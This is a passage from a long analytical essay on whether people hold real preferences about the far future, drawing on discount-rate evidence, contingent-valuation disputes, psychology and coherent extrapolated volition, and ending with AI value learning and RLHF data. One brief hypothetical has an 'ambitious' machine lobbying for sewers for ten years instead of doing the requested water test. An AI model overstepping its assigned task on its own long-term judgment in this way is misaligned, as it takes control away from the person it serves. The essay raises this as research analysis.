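People may also feel that they mustn't leave their own poison behind, without particularly wanting people in the far future to flourish. A camper may carefully put out her fire but never think of planting trees for the next visitors. If Swedes think like her, they wouldn't necessarily pay to protect people in the far future from a natural danger, such as an asteroid, that would kill as many as the poison would.

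The rules for Yucca Mountain, a proposed American repository that never opened, are close to an official statement of how far such a duty extends. In 2008 the Environmental Protection Agency limited the yearly radiation dose from the site to 15 millirem for the first 10,000 years, and to 100 millirem from then until a million years from now. Someone living 20,000 years from now would get weaker protection than someone living 2,000 years from now, but the same protection as someone living 900,000 years from now. The agency said the later limit was looser because it is difficult to predict so far ahead. The limits don't look like the result of a constant discount rate, which would have made them meaningless long before the first 10,000 years were over.

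Bostrom replied to Oliver that governments spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for people alive today. This is true, but spending depends on what a problem costs to fix as well as on how much people care about it. Once the fuel is safely in the rock, a second 12 billion kronor would buy almost no additional protection. We can infer that Swedish society is willing to pay about $100 per person to protect the far future from its own waste, but not that it would refuse to pay $1,000, because nobody has asked it to.

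### What buyers pay for very long ownership

House prices provide unusually precise evidence of how much people value the distant future. In Britain and Singapore, people can buy a home outright, as a freehold, or buy a lease on it for a fixed number of years. Giglio, Maggiori and Stroebel (2015), in *Very Long-Run Discount Rates*, compared the prices of freeholds with those of leases lasting from 99 to 999 years. They found that buyers paid at least 10 percent less for a 100-year lease than for an otherwise identical freehold, and inferred that buyers discount rents a century away at less than 2.6 percent a year. Leases with more than 700 years left sold for about as much as freeholds, which suggests that buyers were responding to the length of the lease rather than to a general dislike of leases.

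The calculation is simple if we assume that the discount rate and the growth of rents are both constant. Let r be the discount rate and g the yearly growth in rents. Rent t years from now is then worth exp(−(r − g)t) times as much as rent today. Adding up all the rents from year T onwards gives the following share of the freehold's price:

share = exp(−(r − g)T)

If ownership from year 100 onwards makes up 12 percent of the price, then exp(−(r − g) × 100) = 0.12. Taking logarithms, we get

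r − g = ln(1/0.12)/100 = 0.0212

or about 2.1 percent a year. At this rate, value halves every 33 years, compared with little more than five in Meyer's river study.

The buyer of a £300,000 house pays £36,000 of that for ownership after the first 100 years. About £12,500 of this is for the far future, from year 150 onwards, and £7.50 is for everything after year 500. These payments alone don't establish that ordinary house buyers care a fair amount about who will live there in the next century.

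Buyers who pay extra for a freehold needn't care about the far future, because they can sell. Suppose every buyer is entirely selfish and moves house after ten years. The first buyer pays £36,000 more for the freehold than for a 100-year lease. Ten years later, that lease would have only 90 years left, so the next buyer should be willing to pay about 15 percent of the price to have the freehold instead. If house prices haven't changed, that is about £44,500. The first buyer has earned 2.1 percent a year on the extra £36,000 without thinking about anyone who will live there in a hundred years. The second buyer can reason the same way about the third. Buyers who each care only about ten years of their own finances can therefore produce a price that appears to show concern for people centuries from now.

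We can learn more from the prices about what people believe. A buyer who expected civilisation to collapse within the century wouldn't pay £36,000 for what comes afterwards, or expect the next buyer to. Because discount rates in this market are so low, most buyers can't think it very likely that London will be empty or lawless in 2130. So if people neglect the 22nd century, it probably isn't because they expect civilisation to collapse first. They may still doubt that a charity or a policy will have the intended effect by then, because institutions are much less durable than the demand for housing.

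### What conduct rules out and what it leaves open

Efforts to prevent human extinction should be the best test, because several of the usual excuses don't apply. Nobody can expect humanity's descendants to be rich if there won't be any. Oliver also argued that extinction is an exception to the difficulty of prediction, since we know that a country no longer exists once everyone in it is dead. (It may still be hard to predict which policies would prevent this.)

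Governments spend very little on some of these risks. The philosopher Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice* (2020) that the body overseeing the international ban on biological weapons had a yearly budget of $1.4 million, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. But this budget seems far too small even for people who care only about themselves, so something other than indifference to later generations must be keeping spending low, such as unfamiliarity with the danger or each country's hope that others will pay.

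Still, no plausible amount of doubt can reconcile people's conduct with giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Barnett mentions an estimate of more than 10^23 potential future people. If each of them counted as much as a living person, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a billion would be worth 10^14 lives, over ten thousand times the number of people alive today. Voters who accepted this could choose to tax everyone to reduce the risk, so a reluctance to pay alone wouldn't explain inaction. They would vote almost entirely on the basis of extinction risk, which no electorate has come close to doing.

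The argument is much weaker if the future is small. If there will be 30 billion future people, as in Spears and Geruso's projection, a one percentage point cut in the risk would save an expected 300 million future lives and 80 million present ones. Someone who counted them all equally would value the cut nearly five times as highly as someone who counted only the living. The other reasons why governments neglect such risks could easily obscure a difference of that size. But few people have heard of that projection, and people don't appear to give equal weight even to strangers alive today.

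People's conduct doesn't show whether they are indifferent to humanity's survival. Oliver granted that governments don't count future people equally, but insisted that this is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive stays happy. The evidence on saving, births, debt and emissions fits people with no wants about the far future and people with weak ones equally well. It also fits people with a strong but satiable want for humanity to continue, who do nothing about it because they think humanity is in no danger.

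To tell these people apart, we would need a choice that predictably affects the far future, requires everyone to give something up, concerns a loss that wealth can't repair, and brings little benefit to anyone now alive. The Swedish repository comes closest, but it is cheap. Bostrom's launch decision would require a far greater sacrifice from people who want humanity to last, since some of them would die during each year of delay. No society has yet faced such a choice, so neither Barnett nor Oliver can point to conduct that shows which way people would go.

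## Whether an answer about a vast outcome expresses a preference

People's conduct leaves it uncertain how much they care about the far future, so we mostly have to rely on what they say when asked. The questions concern enormous outcomes, such as a million lives or the survival of humanity, and it is doubtful whether the answers express preferences at all. Economists and psychologists have debated this since the 1980s, mainly in relation to questions about birds, lakes and oil spills.

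### Paying to save birds

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Many Americans who would never go there still minded the damage. Exxon expected the authorities to put a price on this with contingent valuation, a method in which researchers ask people what they would pay for something that isn't sold in any market. The company hired economists to investigate whether the method works.

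In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) asked shoppers at two malls the most they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil, which migrating birds mistake for water and die in. Each shopper read that the covers would prevent 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 bird deaths a year, and just over 280 people answered each version. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88 respectively, and the median was $25 in all three.

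If people consult a preference between outcomes, and think it better for more birds to live, they should pay more for the larger number. They needn't pay in proportion. Few people can spare $8,000 for 200,000 birds, and people with a satiable want would pay less for each further bird anyway. We can measure the response by assuming that the payment grows with N^a, where N is the number of birds. If a is 1, the payment is proportional to the number, and if a is 0, the number makes no difference. The averages for 2,000 and 200,000 birds give

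a = ln(88/80)/ln(100) = 0.02

so doubling the number of birds raises the payment by about 1.4 percent. To explain this by a satiable want, we would have to suppose that people care enough about 2,000 birds to pay $80 for them, and would then add only $8 for the other 198,000.

Desvousges had expected the survey to pass such a simple test, and later wrote that the result surprised him. The averages are less decisive than they seem, because individual answers ranged from nothing to $1,550. When Desvousges and colleagues adjusted for factors such as age and hunting, their main model gave averages of $59, $59 and $71. They calculated that samples at least twice as large would have made the difference statistically significant, so people may have valued the largest number of birds slightly more. Michael Hanemann, an economist on the other side of the dispute, objected in 1994 that the questionnaires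 also described the three numbers as much less than 1 percent, less than 1 percent and about 2 percent of the bird population. Those percentages sound much more alike than the numbers do.

### Attitudes instead of preferences

Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argue that we should expect results like this. They think people answer such questions by expressing an attitude, which is a more or less intense like or dislike of something. Unlike a preference, an attitude doesn't require comparing outcomes, so a person can have one towards a single thing. Attitudes also depend on how the thing is described, so someone can like meat described as 95 percent fat-free and dislike the same meat described as containing 5 percent fat.

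Someone who reads about the ponds probably pictures an exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil. On this account, the feeling the image evokes largely determines the answer, and the number of birds has little effect unless something draws attention to it. Kahneman and colleagues call this "extension neglect" and report it in other settings too. For example, people who have held a hand in painfully cold water judge the experience mainly by how bad a typical moment was, and largely neglect how long it lasted. In one experiment they cite, people also neglected the number of human lives at stake, and would pay no more for a programme that saved ten times as many.

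Kahneman and Ritov had earlier asked 1,441 visitors to a San Francisco museum about 37 public problems, such as the threat to the peregrine falcon from pollution. Each visitor used one of four scales: how much they would pay towards a solution, whether they would support it politically, how important the problem was, or how satisfying it would be to contribute. The average rankings were similar across the four scales, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.87. Kahneman and colleagues infer that all four answers mostly express the same feeling. But people with ordinary preferences would presumably also pay more for what they find important, so this result alone doesn't favour attitudes over preferences as the explanation.

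Their evidence that context changes people's answers is harder to dismiss. People who were first asked whether they would pay $5 to save 50,000 seabirds a year from oil spills then named an average amount of $20.30. When the first question used $400, the average was $143.12. In another study, some people rated the importance of only one problem. Those who saw damage to coral reefs rated it 3.78, and those who saw an increase in bone marrow cancer among the elderly rated it 3.24. The order reversed among people who had just rated the other problem, who gave the cancer 4.26 and the reefs 3.62. The reefs seem important for an environmental problem and the cancer minor for a health problem, but people who compare the two also take into account that they care more about health.

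Answers about the far future follow a similar pattern. In the study by Syropoulos and colleagues, people's answers hardly depended on the time horizon until they had a second one to compare it with. If the attitude account is right, someone who strongly agrees that we should protect future generations has told us that she feels warmly towards them, but very little about whether she would rather humanity lasted 10,000 years than 1,000. The account would also help explain why most people in the SoGive survey agreed with two conflicting statements, since they could like the sound of both.

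Kahneman and colleagues conclude that people have attitudes rather than preferences, "perhaps in every domain, but certainly in the domain of public concerns". This seems too strong, because they also found that people respond to size when they can compare several cases. In one experiment, each person judged declines of different sizes in various animal populations, and people gave more money for larger declines. But a larger decline raised the amount they gave by about the same sum whether they loved the species or hardly cared about it. If they had been valuing individual animals, the amount should have risen more for the species they loved.

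### Whether a better survey would help

Richard Carson, an economist who helped design Alaska's survey of the damage from the spill, accepts that surveys can produce results like those for the birds. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope* (1997), he asks whether good design can generally avoid them. He counts over 30 tests that compared separate groups of people, and thinks they show that insensitivity is not typical. He also rechecks Kahneman's much-quoted finding that Toronto residents would pay "only slightly" more to protect the fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in one small area. By Carson's reading of the original graph, they would pay 50 percent more.

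People can also have good reasons to pay the same for two goods that look different to the researcher. Carson describes a survey in which one group can pay to protect a habitat for five endangered species and another can pay to protect it for two. The second group may reason that protecting the habitat will protect all five. Marta might pay as much to stop a mine for 100 years as for 1,000, because she expects a company refused for a century will never come back. Respondents may also doubt that anyone can deliver the larger good, or take a vaguely described good as a symbol of a larger one.

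Carson thinks that if people would really give up money to protect a lake, economists should count that amount as the lake's value, even if people are paying for the moral satisfaction of helping. That may be enough for pricing a policy, but we need to know what people want. If Marta is buying the satisfaction of having contributed, she could get it from any respectable cause, and her payment doesn't show that she prefers a clean river in 2500 to a dirty one.

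Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation*, says that a good survey must, among other things, convince respondents that the government is considering a specific plan, that the plan would work, that everyone would have to pay, and that their answers may influence the decision. The questionnaire for the Alaskan survey ran to 39 pages, with another 14 of maps and photographs. Nobody can meet these conditions for a plan to improve life in 2500, since respondents would be right to doubt that any government can promise results so far ahead. So even if Carson is right about surveys on oil spills, his defence doesn't extend to most questions about the far future.

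Exxon paid for the bird study and Alaska paid for Carson's survey, so both sides had a stake in the dispute. Some results that support Carson's side also have other possible explanations. In one study, people would pay more to repair pesticide damage to peregrine falcons, bald eagles and two obscure kinds of fish than to help the fish alone. Kahneman and colleagues object that people may care more about eagles than about fish, in which case the result is not evidence about how people respond to numbers.

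Kevin Boyle, one of the economists who ran the bird study, wrote in 2010 that tests which show each person only one amount are more demanding than markets, where shoppers can compare what is on offer. He noted a trend towards surveys that let people choose between several levels of damage, in which size tends to affect answers more. A far-future version would ask Marta about 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years together. We would then have to decide whether the comparison helped her express a ranking she already had or prompted her to invent one.

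### How large a response is large enough

A survey passes the usual test if people say they would pay more for a larger benefit, even if only slightly more. In 1993 a panel chaired by two Nobel laureates, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow, set a stricter standard. It said it would judge a survey unreliable if it showed "inadequate responsiveness to the scope of the environmental insult", though this wording doesn't specify how much responsiveness is adequate.

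Carson and Robert Mitchell described a study in which people would pay $3.78 to remove a small risk from chlorinated drinking water and $15.23 to remove one about 600 times as large. The survey passes the usual test. With the formula from the bird study, a is about 0.22, so doubling the risk raises the payment by 16 percent. Kahneman and colleagues consider this far too little for economic theory. They favour a stricter test proposed by the economist Peter Diamond. People should pay as much for two things together as they would for the first plus what they would add for the second once they had the first, ignoring the fact that the first purchase leaves them with less money. In the bird study, this means telling another group that 2,000 birds are already safe and asking what they would pay to save the other 198,000. If they say about $80 again, the answers can't come from one consistent preference.

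Carson replies that any test of how large the difference should be relies on strong assumptions that are unlikely to hold for the goods in question. In 2012, Desvousges and two co-authors showed that they could apply their criteria for an adequate response to very few earlier surveys, because the rest lacked the necessary data. They also criticised a 2009 survey by Chapman's team, and Chapman, Bishop and colleagues responded in *On the adequacy of scope test results* (2016). Also in 2012, the economist Jerry Hausman concluded that respondents "invent their answers on the fly". The OECD reports his conclusion and names several economists who disagree.

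Whichever interpretation is right, people who pay more for a larger outcome probably rank it higher, but the amounts may be useless as weights. If the value of 0.22 from the water study also held for the number of future people, which is a guess, respondents would value a future with eight trillion people about four and a half times as much as one with eight billion. An economist who read this as a preference would say that they value additional people much less as the number grows. Kahneman and colleagues would say that they value a mental image of future people, and add a little because the number sounds large.

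### Whether distance makes people think abstractly

Questions about the far future have a further difficulty that questions about birds don't. According to the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope's construal-level theory, people think about distant events more abstractly than near ones, focusing on their purpose and general character rather than the practical details. In a 1998 experiment, people described activities such as reading a science fiction book. Those who imagined doing it the next day tended to give descriptions like turning pages, while those who imagined doing it a year later tended to give descriptions like broadening their horizons. Students choosing assignments for a later date also cared more about how interesting the work was and less about how hard it would be.

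If this is right, Marta could rank the same two rivers differently depending on the date, even if her values stayed the same. She might choose the wild river for 2500 because she loves nature, but the one with embankments for next spring because her cellar floods.

The evidence for the theory is weaker than it once seemed. Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments in 2015 and found a reliable, medium-sized effect of distance on abstract thinking. But journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the results in 2022, correcting for this bias, and concluded that psychologists had substantially overestimated both the size of the effect and the evidence for it. Experiments on time also typically compare days or weeks with months or a year. The effect might be stronger at 500 years, or it might level off long before that, since people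 may already think of an event in ten years about as abstractly as they can.

Even a large effect wouldn't show that answers about distant times are worthless. Marta's abstract answer may be a good guide to her principles even if it poorly predicts what she would choose if she had to live by the river. Nobody now alive will have to live by the river in 2500, so it isn't obvious that her thoughts about her cellar are a better guide to what she wants for that year.

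### Whether talk about the future is mainly for show

In *What About The Future Matters?*, Robin Hanson goes further than the theory and suggests that people talk about distant times mainly to make a good impression. Distant times would suit this purpose because nobody can test what the speaker says. If Marta tells her friends that she will help clean the river on Saturday, they can check whether she turns up, but they have no such way to check how much she cares about the river in 2500.

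One of Hanson's readers offered another explanation for the weight that people in the studies by Bain and colleagues gave to kindness. The reader argued that early humans could see which habits were damaging their group's morals but lacked the technology to knowingly shape the distant future in other ways. People might therefore focus on moral character because it was the part of the future their ancestors could influence. The reader admitted that this explanation assumes natural selection between groups or some form of cultural evolution, so it is as speculative as Hanson's.

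Many of the surveys are also anonymous, so respondents can't use their answers to impress people they know. Habits formed in company may persist in private, but if people expressed concern mainly to impress others, we would expect them to express noticeably less of it in anonymous surveys. Researchers could test this by telling half of the participants that they will have to read their answers aloud to the group.

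A deeper problem is that a want can be sincere even if people acquired it because others admire it. Someone may learn the piano to impress her parents and still play decades later when no one is listening. Hanson could be right about why people talk about the far future as they do, and some of them could still mind very much if it went badly.

### No preference to find

Each of these findings can be read in at least three ways. On the first reading, people give weak or shifting answers because they have no preference to express.

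1. If a person prefers one outcome to another, she ranks them the same way however we describe them.
2. People's answers about vast outcomes change with the wording, the order of the questions and the numbers they have just heard.
3. Nothing in their conduct shows a more stable ranking.
4. So we have no good reason to think that they have preferences about these outcomes.

The first premise is stricter than it looks, because a person can have a firm preference and still fail to recognise an option under an unusual description. The shift between versions of the extinction question could partly be due to this. The second premise applies better to amounts of money and points on a scale than to rankings. The average amount people named for the seabirds ranged from $20 to $143, depending on the number they had just heard, but there is no sign that any version of the question led them to want more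 birds to die.

Defenders of this reading can answer that liking birds is enough to make someone want fewer of them to die. A real preference, they can say, would also require her to rank outcomes that she likes about equally, or likes for different reasons, and people's answers become inconsistent when they try to do this. That seems fair, but it isn't specific to the far future. If Kahneman and colleagues are right that people may lack preferences in every domain, then Marta may have none about her pension either, and we still need some way to describe what she wants for her old age.

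Even if people construct their preferences when asked, as some psychologists hold, those preferences needn't be arbitrary. If somebody tells Marta for the first time about a plan that would poison the river in 2151, she will reject it at once, and she would have rejected it on any other day, because she constructs her answer from values she already has. Construction counts against a preference only if the person could as easily have constructed the opposite one.

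### Some rankings and many gaps

Marta could also have a real but partial preference, with firm rankings of some outcomes and gaps between others. Suppose she has no exact weight for a stranger's life in 500 years. Any weight between a thousandth and a tenth of a present life seems acceptable to her, and she prefers one option only if it comes out better on all these weights. She then prefers saving k future people to saving one person today if

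k × 1/1,000 > 1

which means more than 1,000 people. She prefers saving the person today if k × 1/10 < 1, which means fewer than ten. If k is between ten and 1,000, she has no ranking.

If a researcher requires her to answer anyway, her answer will depend on what the question brings to mind. If the question reminds her that governments fail, she may save one person today rather than 100 later, and a different question may lead her to save the 100. But no ordinary rewording should lead her to save one person today rather than a million later. So this reading can explain why Frederick got such different discount rates from different versions of his survey. If it is right, wording should matter a great deal for some trade-offs and hardly at all for others.

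We would see a similar pattern if Marta had an exact weight but applied it carelessly, because people make most of their mistakes when two options are nearly equal. The small improvement test can help distinguish this from a gap. Suppose she finds 100 future lives about as good as one present life. If she has an exact weight, raising the number to 200 should make her prefer the future lives. If she has a gap, she may be just as undecided at 200 or at 500.

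The gap's sharp edges are also suspicious. Marta would struggle to say why she can rank 1,001 lives above one but can't rank 999 above one, and a researcher could probably move the edges by mentioning other numbers first. If the edges move so far that hardly any rankings remain, a partial preference is hard to distinguish from having no preference. The bird study doesn't show how often this happens. If people find any price from $5 to $500 acceptable for saving either 2,000 birds or 200,000, separate groups could easily give the same average, even though nearly everyone would choose to save the larger number if they saw both.

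### A preference that reflection would bring out

The third possibility is that Marta has a preference about the far future but hasn't yet worked out what it is. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed an idea of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) to say what a very powerful AI should aim at. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has followed his request without giving him what he wanted. To find out what he wanted, we have to work out what he would choose if he knew where the diamond was.

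Yudkowsky extends this from facts about boxes to a person's whole outlook. He says we should ask what people would wish if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. He noted in the text that he had revised his views within two days, but he kept the central idea. In Arbital's later *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, the question is what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly. The AI would act only as far as most people would then want the same things.

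Yudkowsky describes three ways such an extrapolation can go badly for a single person. The first, which he calls "spread", is that we can't predict the result, or that it depends on chance. If Marta thought for a year about the two rivers of 2500, she might come to prefer the embankments or the woods depending on which books she happened to read.

"Muddle" means self-contradiction. Yudkowsky's example is a person who wouldn't want a banana tomorrow if he got one, but would complain if he didn't get one. Marta is muddled if she would miss the woods in a world with the town and miss the town in a world with the woods.

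"Distance" here means how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now, not how far away it is in time. At a short distance, she would agree as soon as she heard it, as Marta would if we told her that she doesn't want the river poisoned in 2500. At a medium distance, she would need a lot of education and argument before it seemed obvious. At a long distance, she would find it incomprehensible. If a wiser Marta wanted the whole valley turned into something we have no word for, the present Marta could hardly recognise this as her own want.

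In these terms, the third reading needs two assumptions. The first is that the extrapolation has little spread and little muddle, because otherwise there is no single result to find. The second is that the distance is short enough for the result to count as Marta's preference rather than that of another person she could become. The first assumption is plausible for broad matters, such as whether the river is poisoned. If it fails for the two rivers, she has a gap that could close in several ways, as the second reading implies.

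The post *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* challenges the second assumption by comparing a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting well and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to settle an obscure question about a mathematical game. With enough education, the hunter-gatherer might come to care about that question too. But it is odd to say that he wanted to settle it all along, because the education seems to have given him a new want. Most people have thought so little about the year 2500 that any serious reflection on it may also give them new wants.

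One commenter in *CEV*, an online discussion of the proposal, connects it with the abstract thinking that distance may cause. He argues that the people we wish we were are guided by distant ideals, and that ideals differ more than the everyday wants that practical limits force on us. He therefore expects people to agree less the further we extrapolate. He was thinking of disagreement between people, but the same could happen within Marta, if her ideals lead to different futures without practical limits.

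In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2021) criticises a more general view, on which what is valuable for a person depends on what she would value under ideal conditions. There are many such conditions, and they may not lead to the same values. One version of Marta might spend twenty years studying history and want humanity to last for as long as possible. Another might spend them meditating and be at peace with humanity ending, and a third might argue with philosophers every evening and want a small population of very happy people. If these versions disagree, we can't find out what Marta wants by asking what she would want if she were wiser. She could choose the version she trusts most, but she would have to make that choice with her present values, which the reflection was meant to improve. Carlsmith concludes that a person can't forever try to approximate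 an ideal self and has to create herself, often here and now. On his view, Marta may have to decide what she wants for the year 2500, because she doesn't yet have a preference to discover.

Yudkowsky can reply that he anticipated this, which he calls "spread", and that Marta's wiser selves may still all agree on a good deal. Presumably none of the three wants the river poisoned. Carlsmith's point matters most for finer questions, including how many people there should be and how much people today should sacrifice for them.

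### Observations that would separate the readings

Most surveys can't tell these readings apart because they question each person once. Suppose 60 percent of people choose to save 100 lives in 500 years over one life today, and 60 percent do so again six months later. This looks stable. But if everyone answered at random each time, with a 60 percent chance of choosing the future lives, we would get the same totals, and the share of people who gave the same answer twice would be

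0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

or 52 percent. If everyone had a fixed preference and made no mistakes, it would be 100 percent. Researchers therefore need to go back to the same people, and to wait long enough that they have forgotten what they said.

Giving the same answer over time isn't enough to show a preference, because attitudes can be stable too. Somebody who always feels warmly about future generations will give the same answer every year. To find out whether she also ranks outcomes, we have to vary the description and the size of the outcomes separately, holding the other fixed each time. The table shows roughly what to expect under each reading.

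| Test | No preference | Partial preference | Latent preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question months later | Many people change their choice | Broad rankings last, others change | Choices change at first, but last once people have reflected |
| Same outcomes in new words | Choices change on all but the easiest questions | Choices change only within the gaps | Choices change less after reflection |
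| Slightly better version of one option | Little consistent effect | People who couldn't choose still can't | People learn to choose with more facts and time |
| Arguments on both sides | The latest argument wins, and its effect fades | Broad rankings survive, gaps stay open or close in different ways | People reach the same choice whatever the order |

The last test is the most informative, but the experiments on longtermism didn't include it, because participants heard only the case in favour. A better design would give everyone the best cases for and against weighing future people equally, with half hearing them in each order. If most people reach the same view whichever case they hear first, and still hold it a year later, that would be good evidence for a latent preference. If people's views depend on the order, and they then keep those views, they have acquired different preferences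 that their earlier values didn't determine.

The researchers would need several speakers for each side, because a charming lecturer can bring people to the same conclusion without revealing anything they already wanted. They should also let people say that they can't compare the options, which few surveys do. Someone who says this before the arguments, after them and a year later, but always rejects the poisoned river, probably has incomplete preferences that this kind of reflection won't complete.

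## Learning one person's preferences when the data stop at the near future

Engineers who build a machine to act on Marta's behalf may not be able to leave open whether she has a view of the year 2500, as psychologists can while they run another study. A capable machine could make plans that affect that year, and its model of her wants will then rank the results somehow, even if nobody thought about that part of the model.

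### Ambitious and narrow value learning

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two aims for a machine that learns what someone wants. In ambitious value learning, as Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes it, the machine learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if she died tomorrow. In narrow value learning, it learns the subgoals she is pursuing now, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. If Marta wants the river water tested, a narrow machine finds her a laboratory. An ambitious one might conclude that tests do little to achieve what she ultimately wants, and lobby for new sewers for ten years.

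The ambitious aim is attractive because a capable enough machine could make much better long-term plans than any person, including plans nobody would have thought of. Christiano expects us to eventually want to use such plans, and a machine that only corrects mistakes we can recognise won't produce them. The online post *What is ambitious value learning?* similarly argues that a machine that imitates people can at best match them, while one that has learned what they care about could do better by their own standards.

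This works only if Marta has preferences about long-term outcomes or would reach definite ones by reflection. Christiano doubts that there is a unified notion of "what I want" in many of these cases, since people give inconsistent answers even to simple questions about how to balance their own welfare against other people's. More data might not fix this. The post describes a hypothetical designer with unlimited computing power, who can place a person in any simulated environment with false memories and watch what she does. A commenter objects that someone with different life experiences becomes a different person with different values, so the experiments wouldn't yield one complete and consistent set of preferences.

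Narrow value learning looks more feasible, and people already want machines that do it. Christiano also thinks it could achieve more than it first appears to. Some of the goals people have now are very general, such as keeping control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and finding out what they want. A machine could pursue these with great ingenuity and let people decide what the resources are for. It could also help Marta deliberate by catching mistakes she would recognise as mistakes, without knowing what she will conclude. With good enough assistants, she may be able to make and carry out very sophisticated plans herself.

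This requires Marta to have firm wants about how people will make the decision, but those wants can be entirely about the near future. She doesn't need a preference about the year 2500. It also requires that pursuing her present goals do no irreversible damage while she is still making up her mind. If she wants cheap electricity, a narrow machine may help her get it from a plant whose waste will reach the river in 2200. She would probably object if she knew, but she hasn't said or done anything that would lead the machine to check.

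### What people compare when they train language models

Developers of language models already practise a form of value learning on a large scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers from a model, and the developers train it to give answers more like the ones people choose. They usually assume that each answer has a hidden score r, and that a person chooses answer A over answer B with probability

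1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by 2 points wins 88 percent of the time. The developers look for the scores that best fit the choices they have collected.

Companies publish little of what they collect, but researchers can examine open datasets. *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes two typical ones. In the first, from Anthropic, people chose the more helpful and less harmful of two endings to a conversation with an AI assistant. The second uses votes on the online forum Reddit to compare answers to questions about subjects such as science, cooking and legal problems.

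Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025), in *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, had the model GPT-4o suggest reasons for each of 18,319 choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two language models. Clarity was a reason in 48 percent of the choices, thoroughness in 39 percent, accuracy in 29 percent and conciseness in 15 percent. Twenty-one categories covered more than 89 percent of the distinct reasons GPT-4o produced. The largest topic was engineering and technology, at 27 percent.

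The reasons were GPT-4o's guesses, though 50 human raters who judged a sample picked its reason more than 70 percent of the time. Vodrahalli and colleagues also dropped every category that appeared in fewer than 1 percent of the choices, so an occasional concern for later generations would not have shown up in their results. Still, it is hard to see how a visitor could express a preference about the year 2500 by choosing between two explanations of a computer program.

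Many of the comparisons don't come from people. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) describes a training mixture of eight datasets with about 796,000 comparisons in total. The language model GPT-4 judged at least 45 percent of them. According to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), the creators of some datasets used GPT-4 because human judgments were often of low quality.

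Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that even human choices may not express preferences. They draw on the same psychological research that casts doubt on surveys about birds and future lives. When they removed the most inconsistent judges from two datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 percent of the prompts. These judges were judging a text in front of them, which ought to be easier than ranking two distant centuries. A developer who fits scores to such choices can learn a good deal about how people like a recipe explained, but next to nothing about their outcome preferences for the far future.

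### Two people whom everyday choices can't tell apart

Collecting many more choices of an everyday size wouldn't close this gap. Suppose that a machine has watched Marta make decisions about saving lives, and that two functions both fit what it has seen:

U1(x) = x

U2(x) = 10^6 × (1 − exp(−x/10^6))

Here x is the number of lives saved, and a higher U means that Marta likes the outcome better. Her want is linear under U1 and satiable under U2, because U2 never exceeds a million however many lives she saves. At 1,000 lives, U1 is 1,000 and U2 is 999.5, a difference of 0.05 percent.

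We might try to tell U1 and U2 apart by offering Marta a choice between saving 1,000 people for certain and an even chance of saving 2,000. She is indifferent if U1 is right, but if U2 is right she prefers the certain option, so slightly that raising the 2,000 to 2,001 would make up for it. Real people don't choose that precisely. Suppose Marta picks an option that is better by 100 lives only 73 percent of the time, as the formula for comparing answers would predict if 100 lives were worth one point. An observer would then have to watch her choose between the certain option and the gamble over 600,000 times to detect the difference between U1 and U2.

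She now chooses between saving a million people for certain and taking a 1 percent chance of saving a billion. The table shows how much each option is worth on average.

| | A million for certain | A 1% chance of a billion |
|---|---|---|
| U1 (linear) | 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| U2 (satiable) | about 632,000 | 10,000 |

The gamble is ten times as good as the certain option under U1, but the certain option is 63 times as good as the gamble under U2. So a machine that can predict nearly everything Marta does in ordinary life may be unable to predict what she would want here. It could ask her, but her answer would have all the problems that answers about vast outcomes have.

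The same thing happens with time. Suppose Marta and her neighbour both discount by 1 percent a year for the next 80 years, so that each gives a clean river in the 80th year 0.45 of the weight of a clean river now. They agree on every choice whose effects end by then. The neighbour gives no weight to anything later, while Marta's weight stays at 0.45, because everyone born later is equally a stranger to her. The years from the 80th to the 10,000th together therefore matter to her about 80 times as much as the first 80. A machine that continued the 1 percent curve would give those later years too much weight for the neighbour and too little for Marta.

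### Separating what people want from how they plan

A designer could break such ties by choosing the simplest function that fits, which is U1. This rule is sensible in much of science, but it gives us no evidence about Marta. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) shows that the rule also fails to solve a more basic problem, which is that people make mistakes and an observer doesn't know which of their actions are mistakes.

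They describe a person by two things. Her reward function R scores how much she wants each possible action in each situation. Her planner p turns those wants into behaviour, and it includes every bias and failure of self-control she has. An observer sees only the result, p(R). Even if he could perfectly predict everything she would ever do, he couldn't work back to R, because many pairs of wants and planners produce exactly the same behaviour. Suppose Marta walks along the river every day and never gives to the trust that protects it. All of these accounts fit:

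- She wants precisely what she does, and she plans perfectly.
- She wants the opposite of what she does, and she gets it wrong every time.
- She wants nothing, and her behaviour has no connection with any want.

For any set of wants, some planner would turn them into Marta's behaviour. For example, we could say that she wants above all to protect the river in the year 2500, but is terrible at acting on that want.

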